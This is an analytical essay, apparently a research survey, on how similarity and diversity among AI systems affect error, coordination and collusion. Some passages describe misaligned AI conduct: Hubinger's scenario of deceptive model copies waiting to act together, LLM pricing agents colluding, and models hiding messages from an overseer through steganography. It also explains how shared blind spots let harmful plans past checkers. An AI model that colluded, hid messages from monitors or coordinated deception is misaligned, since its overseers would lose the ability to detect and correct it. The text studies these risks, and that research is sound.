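| One of each | 47.5% with the algorithm, 38% without | 85.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and end up slightly worse off than if neither had.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof requires two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the top candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second choice. This makes a second, independent opinion valuable. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them worse off overall.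 Not every more accurate algorithm causes this loss. In the example, the excellent candidate would always be hired if the algorithm never ranked her last.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, show that when no firm can gain by changing its source of advice on its own, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best achievable. This holds for any number of firms and sources, as long as each source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If sources can break this condition freely, the loss has no limit. A shared model with a systematic prejudice might break it, so the guarantee could fail in the cases that cause the most concern.

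In the example, the best outcome requires one firm to do without the algorithm, but neither firm has a reason to volunteer. Diversity that would benefit everyone can therefore disappear. An organisation that runs a mixed group for its own decisions has more reason to keep the diversity, because it both pays for the extra models and gets the benefit.

### Chance, perspective and underlying model

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that major discoveries are more likely to come from varied teams of AI agents than from a single superintelligent model. In their example, early studies seemed to show that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, and research on bacteria nearly stopped. A few dissenters continued it and turned out to be right. Singer and Garzino Demo think a varied team is more likely to keep investigating such an alternative, and can give some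 members cautious roles and others adventurous ones.

Agents can differ because of chance, perspective or their underlying models. Copies of one model give more varied answers if a developer makes their choice of words more random. Instructions can give copies different perspectives, such as by telling one to reason as an economist and another as a political theorist. Agents can also use different underlying models, which can vary in their training data or design.

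Taking the majority answer from repeated tries of one model can correct occasional errors, but it makes frequent errors more likely. Suppose a model answers a yes/no question five times. If it is right on 80% of tries, the majority is right 94% of the time. If it is right on only 20%, the majority is right just 6% of the time.

Giving a model a particular perspective can bring out knowledge that it has but wouldn't otherwise use. An agent told to look for security flaws may notice one that it would have missed while writing the program. But instructions can't supply knowledge the model lacks. Singer and Garzino Demo point out that if a model's training data left out a particular chemical interaction, its internal critics will probably miss it too. For a similar reason, they don't count the experts inside a mixture-of-experts model as a diverse team, because those experts are trained together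 towards one objective.

Using different underlying models offers the best chance of real independence. Singer and Garzino Demo expect models with different designs to be far less likely to make the same mistakes. They argue this without reporting an experiment, and the measured overlap in errors between companies' models suggests only partial independence. Design may matter less than they think, since the small transformer, Mamba and RWKV models described earlier went through the same phases of behaviour in training. Training on different data might help more, but this is hard to arrange when most developers collect the same web pages.

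### More tries or another model

Whether adding a second model helps more than giving the best model extra tries depends partly on whether anyone can recognise a right answer. For example, if a reliable set of tests can check a program, a team needs only one attempt that passes.

Suppose the best model solves most problems on 20% of its tries, but a few unusual ones on only 2%. A weaker model solves most problems on 10% of its tries and the unusual ones on 20%. A company can pay for twenty tries at each problem, either giving all twenty to the best model or giving ten to each model.

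| Problems | Twenty tries by the best model | Ten tries by each |
|---|---|---|
| Most problems | 98.8% solved | 96.3% solved |
| Unusual problems | 33.2% solved | 91.2% solved |

Mixing models is better overall if more than about 4% of the problems are unusual. With only two tries per problem, the threshold is about 31%. A second model therefore helps more as the number of tries per problem grows, because the best model's extra tries are mostly wasted on problems it would solve anyway or can hardly solve at all.

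Without a reliable test, the team must combine answers that may be wrong, and a weak member can make the combined answer worse. If one model is right on 90% of yes/no questions, two others are each right on 60%, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right only 79% of the time. The best way to combine these votes is to ignore the two weaker models.

Mixing works better for numerical estimates, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If n equally good estimates have errors that average zero, and each pair of errors has a correlation r, the average of the estimates has an expected squared error of

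(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

times that of a single estimate. With the correlations from *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (0.91 within one model, 0.59 between models), five answers from one model reduce the squared error by 7%, while one answer from each of five equally good models reduces it by 33%. If the other four models are weaker, the mixed group still does better than repeated answers from the best one until their squared errors are about 48% larger than its own.

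Earlier research on groups of people and animals fits this pattern. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that diversity has mattered more than ability in estimation tasks, but ability has tended to matter more on difficult technical problems.

A fair experiment would compare a mixed team with repeated tries by the best available model, giving both the same budget. If the mixed team is compared with only one try by its best member, its advantage might come entirely from the extra tries.

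### Teams that lose their differences

These calculations assume that each system answers separately, but in many AI teams the agents read one another's work and revise their own. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied what happens to the agents' differences in such teams. They used three tasks:

- **Programming.** One agent wrote code for 280 tasks and four others reviewed it for security, efficiency, correctness and readability.
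- **Hiring.** Four agents rated 8,000 invented CVs, made from 200 pairs of a job and a CV, with 40 versions of each CV that suggested different genders and ethnicities.
- **Peer review.** Three reviewers rated 1,950 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, while other agents summarised the discussion and replied for the papers' authors.

Each team worked for five rounds, and the researchers repeated every experiment ten times. In the basic teams, all the agents were copies of one model and differed only by chance and in the roles they were given.

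The agents became more alike over the rounds, and in most settings the variance of their scores fell to about half its starting value or less. The average score moved towards one end of the scale, by as much as half a point in some cases. The last change was typically less than a fifth the size of the first.

Growing agreement isn't necessarily bad. If four agents make independent errors and all adopt the average of their estimates, their expected squared error falls to a quarter of one agent's. If they all copy one agent instead, they agree just as closely, but their expected error doesn't fall. Higher scores for code may also be deserved, since the programmer revised it after each review and the overall rate of security flaws fell by up to half.

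But some of the agreement was clearly harmful. Certain kinds of security flaw became more common over the rounds in code that the reviewers considered ready for use, and many of these flaws were the same across models. In hiring, the researchers told one agent for two rounds to favour stereotypical candidates. The bias spread to the other agents and remained after the researchers withdrew the instruction. In peer review, the gap between research fields' average scores widened.

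Ganesh and colleagues then built teams from different models. They tried all six ways of pairing three models as programmer and reviewers, gave each hiring agent a different model, and varied the models in peer review. The same problems appeared, and the researchers report no noticeable benefit from mixing. They suggest that models from different families share many blind spots.

This is good evidence against relying on a mix of models to fix a team whose members interact, but it doesn't show how a mixed group would do if its members worked separately. Interaction can spread one agent's mistake to the whole team, including agents that would not have made it alone. A hospital that wants independent opinions should therefore collect each model's diagnosis before showing it the other models' diagnoses.

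### Systems with different values as checks on one another

Some researchers want AI systems to differ in their values as well as their abilities. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) describes a proposal by Hector Zenil and colleagues for "agentic neurodivergence", an ecosystem of AI systems with different goals, values and approaches. They argue mathematically that nobody can guarantee that a sufficiently powerful AI is perfectly aligned, because it will explore behaviour nobody predicted. They would instead let many partly aligned systems compete and cooperate, with none allowed to dominate, so that the others can counterbalance any system that becomes harmful.

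To test the idea, the researchers gave AI systems different roles. Some put human welfare first, some put the environment first, and some had no particular values. The researchers asked the systems ethically provocative questions and tried to push them towards extreme positions. Commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude were hard to push into harmful positions, which also made them harder to correct if they were already misaligned. Open models were easier to influence and expressed a wider range of views, which the researchers consider more resilient.

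The test gives limited support to the proposal. The agents got their roles from instructions, which gave them different perspectives but not necessarily different abilities to notice danger. The openness to influence that makes a system easy to correct also makes it easy to corrupt, as when one biased agent influenced a whole hiring team. The unpredictability argument doesn't clearly favour an ecosystem either, because a group of unpredictable systems may also be unpredictable.

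The main objection is that systems with different values may still fail in the same way. An agent that cares most about human welfare and one that cares most about the environment would both want to stop a plan to poison a river. But if both run on the same model, and it can't recognise the chemical, neither will object.

Even a small shared weakness can remove most of the protection. Suppose three systems check every plan, and each misses 10% of the harmful ones. If they miss plans independently, one harmful plan in a thousand gets past all three. Now suppose each system still misses 10%, but 5% of harmful plans fall into a blind spot common to all three. Even if their other misses are independent, about 5% of harmful plans get past all three, fifty times as many as before. The risk would be greater if whoever made the plans knew about the blind spot and aimed for it.

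An organisation choosing a second checker should therefore test it on the harmful plans that the first one missed. The second checker adds protection only by catching some of those plans, whether or not its values differ from the first one's.

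## What likeness and difference do to coordination

AI systems that share a blind spot are poor checks on one another, but likeness may also help them act together. In his 2020 forecast, Hubinger argued that advanced AI systems would cooperate very easily because they would have similar structures and perhaps nearly the same weights. He therefore thought it relatively unlikely that AI systems would cause a disaster by failing to coordinate or reach a bargain.

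He also expected the systems to be either all aligned or all misaligned, so people with aligned AI would never have to fight or bargain with misaligned AI. But the alignment of the first advanced system would be critical, since later systems would probably share it. People might also get no warning of deception. A lone deceptive system that is about to be replaced by a different one may act too early and expose itself, whereas many systems with the same goals could wait and then act all at once.

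One commenter objected that the argument about cooperation would also apply to humans, who are structurally similar to each other but still fail to coordinate and bargain. The commenter added that even identical systems can come into conflict if they have indexical preferences. Hubinger agreed that AI systems would have such preferences, at least if they were aligned with users who have them, but he thought most of the danger in bargaining comes from aligned systems facing misaligned ones. His confidence therefore depends more on whether systems are similarly aligned than on whether they are similarly built, and it should be lower if two models fine-tuned from the same base model can end up with different goals.

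The commenter also expected warnings that don't require a second, different AI. People might catch a misaligned but clumsy system in the act, or a researcher might demonstrate the fault. Hubinger answered that a joint attempt is harder to bungle, and that a system has less reason to gamble before it is replaced if its successor will have similar goals. The second reason fails if the goals are indexical, because a system that wants *itself* to keep running gains nothing from a successor that wants the same for itself.

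Copies also see different inputs, which makes it harder for them to wait together. If each of 100 deceptive copies has an independent 1% chance of misjudging its situation and acting too early, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. The copies would have to judge consistently across very different conversations, and shared weights don't guarantee that.

### Two copies and ten units

Suppose two copies of one model must divide ten units of computing time between their users. Each copy names an amount without knowing the other's. If the amounts add up to ten or less, each user gets what their copy named, and otherwise neither gets anything. If the copies have the same instructions and follow a fixed rule, they will name the same amount, and the best amount is five. Two different systems might name six and five, leaving both users with nothing. So likeness can help even though each user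 wants as much as possible.

But the copies may have different information. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the first user can get five units from another supplier, and only the first copy knows if so. The second copy makes a single offer in whole units, and the first accepts if the offer beats its user's alternative. The first copy would always accept six, which leaves the second user with four. It would accept one only if its user has no alternative, but that leaves the second user with nine, for an average of 4.5 across both cases. The second copy therefore offers one, and the talks fail half the time. When they do, the first user gets five units elsewhere and the second gets none, although both would have preferred a split of six and four.

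*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) calls such an outcome *conflict*, meaning any result among agents with partly different interests that could be better for someone without being worse for anyone else. The paper warns that general progress in AI may not prevent these failures, because they come from the agents' incentives rather than a lack of ability. In the example, the second copy may know exactly how the first one reasons, but the fact it needs is in the first user's correspondence. The first copy can't just announce that its user has an alternative, because the same claim would be useful even if it were false.

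The problem would disappear if the first copy could prove that it had a quotation from the other supplier. It would show the quotation whenever it had one, so the second copy could conclude from silence that there was none. The second copy would then offer six in one case and one in the other, and the talks would always succeed.

Some decision theorists think that copies have a special reason to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 2 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting therefore earns one more unit whatever the other player does. But a copy might reason that its twin will probably make the same choice. If the probability of this is q, then

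average payoff after cooperating = 2q

average payoff after defecting = q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q.

Cooperating has the higher expected payoff if q is above 3/4. This calculation uses *evidential decision theory*, which treats one's own choice as evidence about what others will do. Critics reply that choosing to cooperate doesn't cause the twin to cooperate, so defecting still yields one more unit.

Current models don't seem to cooperate for this reason without encouragement. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried every pairing of six models in four games of this general kind, and the models defected throughout when each game was played only once. This shows that likeness alone isn't enough, since two copies can both defect even though both would do better if they cooperated. It doesn't refute the argument for cooperating with a copy, which applies only if a model believes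 that its opponent reasons as it does.

### Conventions

Agents can fail to coordinate even when they want exactly the same outcome. Hammond and colleagues call this *miscoordination*. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both safe, but only if everyone chooses the same side. Each is a *convention*, one of several ways to act together that works only if everyone chooses it.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game to illustrate the problem. Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9, but the players get nothing unless they choose the same lever. The usual way to train such players is *self-play*, in which a developer trains them together. They settle on one of the nine better levers and then earn 1 every time, as would any two copies of them.

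A player from a separate training run has probably settled on a different lever. If each run is equally likely to settle on any of the nine, two such players match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. They would do much better if both chose the lever that pays 0.9, because it is the only one they can both identify without agreeing on names for the levers.

Hu and colleagues' training method, *other-play*, randomly relabels the levers for each player in ways that leave the game unchanged. A player that favours one of the nine then matches its partner only one time in nine, even during training, so it learns to choose the lever that pays 0.9.

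They also tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. The maximum score is 25. For each method, they trained 12 players that differed in the random starting points and small details of their networks.

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
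| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Extra task and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The extra task was to predict whether a card was safe to play or discard. In one failed pairing, a player hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". These players had almost the same learning method and equal ability, yet they could hardly play together. Systems can therefore be alike in method and ability but use different conventions.

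Other-play also helped with human partners. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with a player trained by other-play and 9.15 with one trained by self-play.

But the developer must tell the training program which relabellings leave the game unchanged, and finding them is a hard computing problem, as Cui, Hu and colleagues note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022). They instead train a series of players, each of which learns to play well with the previous one, and report competitive results in Hanabi. This wouldn't solve the lever game. If the first player chooses at random, the second earns 0.1 on average from a lever that pays 1 and 0.09 from the distinct one. The second player therefore picks one of the nine levers that pay 1, and second players from separate training runs may pick different ones.

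Developers also need to agree on a training method. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes the problem as finding the best algorithm to recommend to players who share no labels. If one developer uses other-play and another uses self-play, their players will choose different levers every time.

Language models have shared labels because they learn from much the same text. When Parikh asked models to name a tree, oak was by far their most common answer, so two models from different companies could usually name the same tree without communicating.

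Copies of the same model can stop sharing a convention after fine-tuning. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 to move right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to move left, as in India. Together the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 before fine-tuning. The researchers chose rules that conflict, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary fine-tuning would cause such failures.

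### When only one can have the place

Sometimes agents need to act differently. Suppose three delivery robots want to use one charging point, and none can see what the others will do. If each independently asks for it with probability 1/3, the chance that two or more ask is

1 − (2/3)³ − 3 × (1/3) × (2/3)² = 7/27, or 25.9%.

Exactly one robot asks 44.4% of the time, and none asks the remaining 29.6%.

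Robots that follow identical fixed rules do worse. If every robot asks unless the charging point was overcrowded last time, all three ask in the first round, none in the second, and all three again in the third. The charging point is overcrowded half the time and no robot ever charges. Copies can avoid this if each makes its own random choice, because the danger comes from making identical decisions.

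In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) tested language models on games like this one. They ran 43 experiments of 30 to 100 rounds, with three or four agents and one or two places. The agents saw how many of them had asked for a place in recent rounds but couldn't communicate. In some games with three agents and one place, all the agents had the same personality instructions.

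| Instructions to all three agents | Rounds in which two or more asked |
|---|---|
| Be cautious and avoid crowds | 25% |
| Do the opposite of most people | 70% |
| Expect recent patterns to continue | 81% |
| Be optimistic | 89% |

The 25.9% from random choices, which Mori and Johnson use for comparison, is a demanding standard for agents told to maximise their own payoffs. An agent won a point if it asked alone or if it stayed away while both others asked, and lost a point otherwise. With those payoffs, if all three agents independently ask half the time, none can gain by changing its behaviour, and two or more ask in 50% of rounds. Three of the four groups still did worse than that.

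One proposed explanation is that agents overload a shared resource because similar reasoning leads them to move together. In these groups, however, the agents' choices were almost uncorrelated from round to round. The optimists may simply have asked too often, since three independent agents that each ask 80% of the time will overload a resource with room for one in about 90% of rounds. These groups used large models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so similar instructions can lead agents to ask at similar rates even when their models come from different developers.

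With four agents and two places, larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. Independent agents pursuing their own payoffs would overload it in about 57%, so the smaller models did about as well as we could expect. Mori and Johnson warn that the runs with larger and smaller models also differed in other ways, so size may not explain the gap.

### Agreement between unlike systems

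Systems that must act together often need to agree on the facts first. In 1976, the economist Robert Aumann proved that if two ideal reasoners have the same *prior* (their beliefs before seeing any evidence) and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

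Suppose two systems are inspecting a pump, and each starts with a 50% probability that it is faulty. Each runs its own test, which is right 80% of the time. The first system's test indicates a fault, so its probability rises to 80%. The second system's test indicates no fault, so its probability falls to 20%. When they exchange these numbers, each can work out the other's test result. The two results cancel out, and both systems return to 50%.

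Now suppose the second system started at 10%. After they exchange results, the first system returns to 50% and the second to 10%. They have the same evidence, and neither has made an error in reasoning. But Aumann's theorem doesn't apply because their priors were different, and repeating their arguments won't resolve the disagreement.

More evidence can bring the two systems closer to agreement. If five further tests all indicate a fault, the first system's estimate rises to 99.9% and the second's to 99.1%, which is close enough for most purposes. But this only works if they agree on what the tests mean. If the second system believes that somebody has swapped the labels on the testing machine, each new result will push their estimates further apart.

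Training gives a model something like a prior, because it determines what the model will conclude from a given prompt. Copies of a model have the same weights, so they come closest to sharing a prior, though language models are not ideal reasoners. Models from different developers may have learned from different data with different inductive biases. Evidence that another training run would have produced a different prior might lead a model to rely less on its own. But how far it should move towards another model's view is a matter of judgement, and the two models may disagree about that too.

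Copies may therefore agree more easily, but they may also agree on the same mistake.

Systems that differ may also use the same word for different things. Suppose one hospital's system calls patients "low risk" if their chance of complications is below 10%, while another's uses a cutoff of 5%. If the first describes a patient with an 8% chance as low risk, the second will underestimate the danger. The systems can avoid this by exchanging percentages instead of labels. It is harder to translate a category that the other system lacks, such as one based on a type of scan it can't read. Vision and language models represent broad categories alike but differ in finer distinctions, so translation between them may work for "car" and fail for "the car most like this one".

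Hammond and colleagues add that agents need to connect words to actions in the same way, which may be difficult if they use different tools. One system might respond to "remove the file" by moving it to a recoverable folder, and another by erasing it permanently.

### When coordination is unwelcome

AI systems can also cooperate when people don't want them to. Hammond and colleagues call this *collusion*, and the standard example is companies that cooperate to keep prices high. If similar systems collude more easily, a mixture of systems might protect customers.

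Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this with four inexpensive models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. In each simulated market, four sellers set prices for 200 rounds without communicating. Lee measured collusion by

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 for ordinary competition and 1 if the sellers do as well as a single monopolist. Markets with four copies of one model scored 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. The negative score doesn't mean low prices. GPT's prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying.

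The table compares each mixed market with the average for markets that each used only one of its models. Each figure is an average of 20 runs or is calculated from such averages.

| Models in the mixed market | Average of same-model markets | Mixed market |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.52 | 0.33 |
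| Claude and GPT | 0.32 | −0.04 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 0.04 | −0.11 |
| One of each | 0.40 | 0.02 |

Mixing models had no consistent effect on collusion. Lee emphasises that the market with one of each model was significantly less collusive, but none of the seven differences remains significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Lee also describes an earlier experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in which pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

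The models' pricing habits seem to matter more than whether the models are the same. Gemini always opened at a price of 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, both above the monopoly price of 2.05, and both usually lowered their prices afterward. Four copies of Gemini therefore start at the same price, but it isn't necessarily a good one. In 4 of 20 runs they stayed at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half what it would have earned under ordinary competition. In mixed markets, Gemini tended to keep its prices high while Claude and DeepSeek undercut it slightly and made more money.

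*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the differences between AI sellers, mainly using versions of one open model, DeepSeek-R1. Two sellers told to maximise long-run profit raised prices 22% above the competitive level.

| Difference between the two sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| One plans for the long run, the other for the short run | 10% |
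| One has more data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One is a simple trial-and-error program | 2% to 8% |
| One model is less than half the size of the other | 21% |

Differences in goals, information and learning method all weakened collusion, but a difference in size barely affected it. The larger model led and the smaller one followed. Because the effect depends on how the models differ, a regulator can't prevent collusion simply by requiring competitors to use different models.

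Shared knowledge may also help systems hide their cooperation. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which one model tried to hide messages for another inside innocent-looking text while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%. Success rates rose considerably when the sender and receiver had background knowledge that the overseer lacked. An overseer from another developer might lack knowledge that two copies share, while a third copy would have that knowledge but might also share their goals.

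### What shared protocols can settle

A *protocol* is an agreed set of rules for how systems communicate and act, and different systems can follow the same one. Protocols work well when everyone wants the same outcome. One lever player can announce its choice and the other can follow, since neither has a reason to lie. If the delivery robots have numbers and take turns, the charging point is in use every round and never overcrowded. Protocols can also require systems to send percentages instead of labels such as "low risk". Protocols don't help if the agents have no time to communicate or don't realise that they need to coordinate.

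If interests conflict, a protocol must also change the incentives. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose the players sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the other player 2. The lone defector then gets 1 and the other player gets 2, so cooperating earns 1 more than defecting, whatever the other player does. Another solution is a *mediator* that plays for anyone who asks. It cooperates for both players if both ask, and defects for a player who asks alone. Asking the mediator then never leaves a player worse off than playing directly.

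Tewolde and colleagues found that contracts and mediators were most effective at getting capable models to cooperate. Playing the same game repeatedly also helped, but much less when partners kept changing. Contracts and mediators became even more effective when the researchers simulated a population in which the most successful models spread. This suggests that different systems can cooperate without becoming alike, but only if somebody can enforce the contract or guarantee that the mediator follows its rules. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that earlier studies had found differences between developers' models in such games, though those studies used older models or only one type of game.

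Exchanging evidence won't remove a disagreement that comes from different priors. Requiring systems to be honest won't reveal private facts unless others can check those facts. Better communication can also make collusion easier, since sellers can use it to agree on prices.

There is also no neutral way to choose a protocol for dividing things. Suppose two users share ten units of computing time, and one needs eight while the other needs four. If the time is split equally, with any surplus going to whoever still needs it, they get six and four. If it is split in proportion to need, they get about 6.7 and 3.3. Both rules are reasonable, but each user does better under a different one, so their copies would have to bargain over the protocol.
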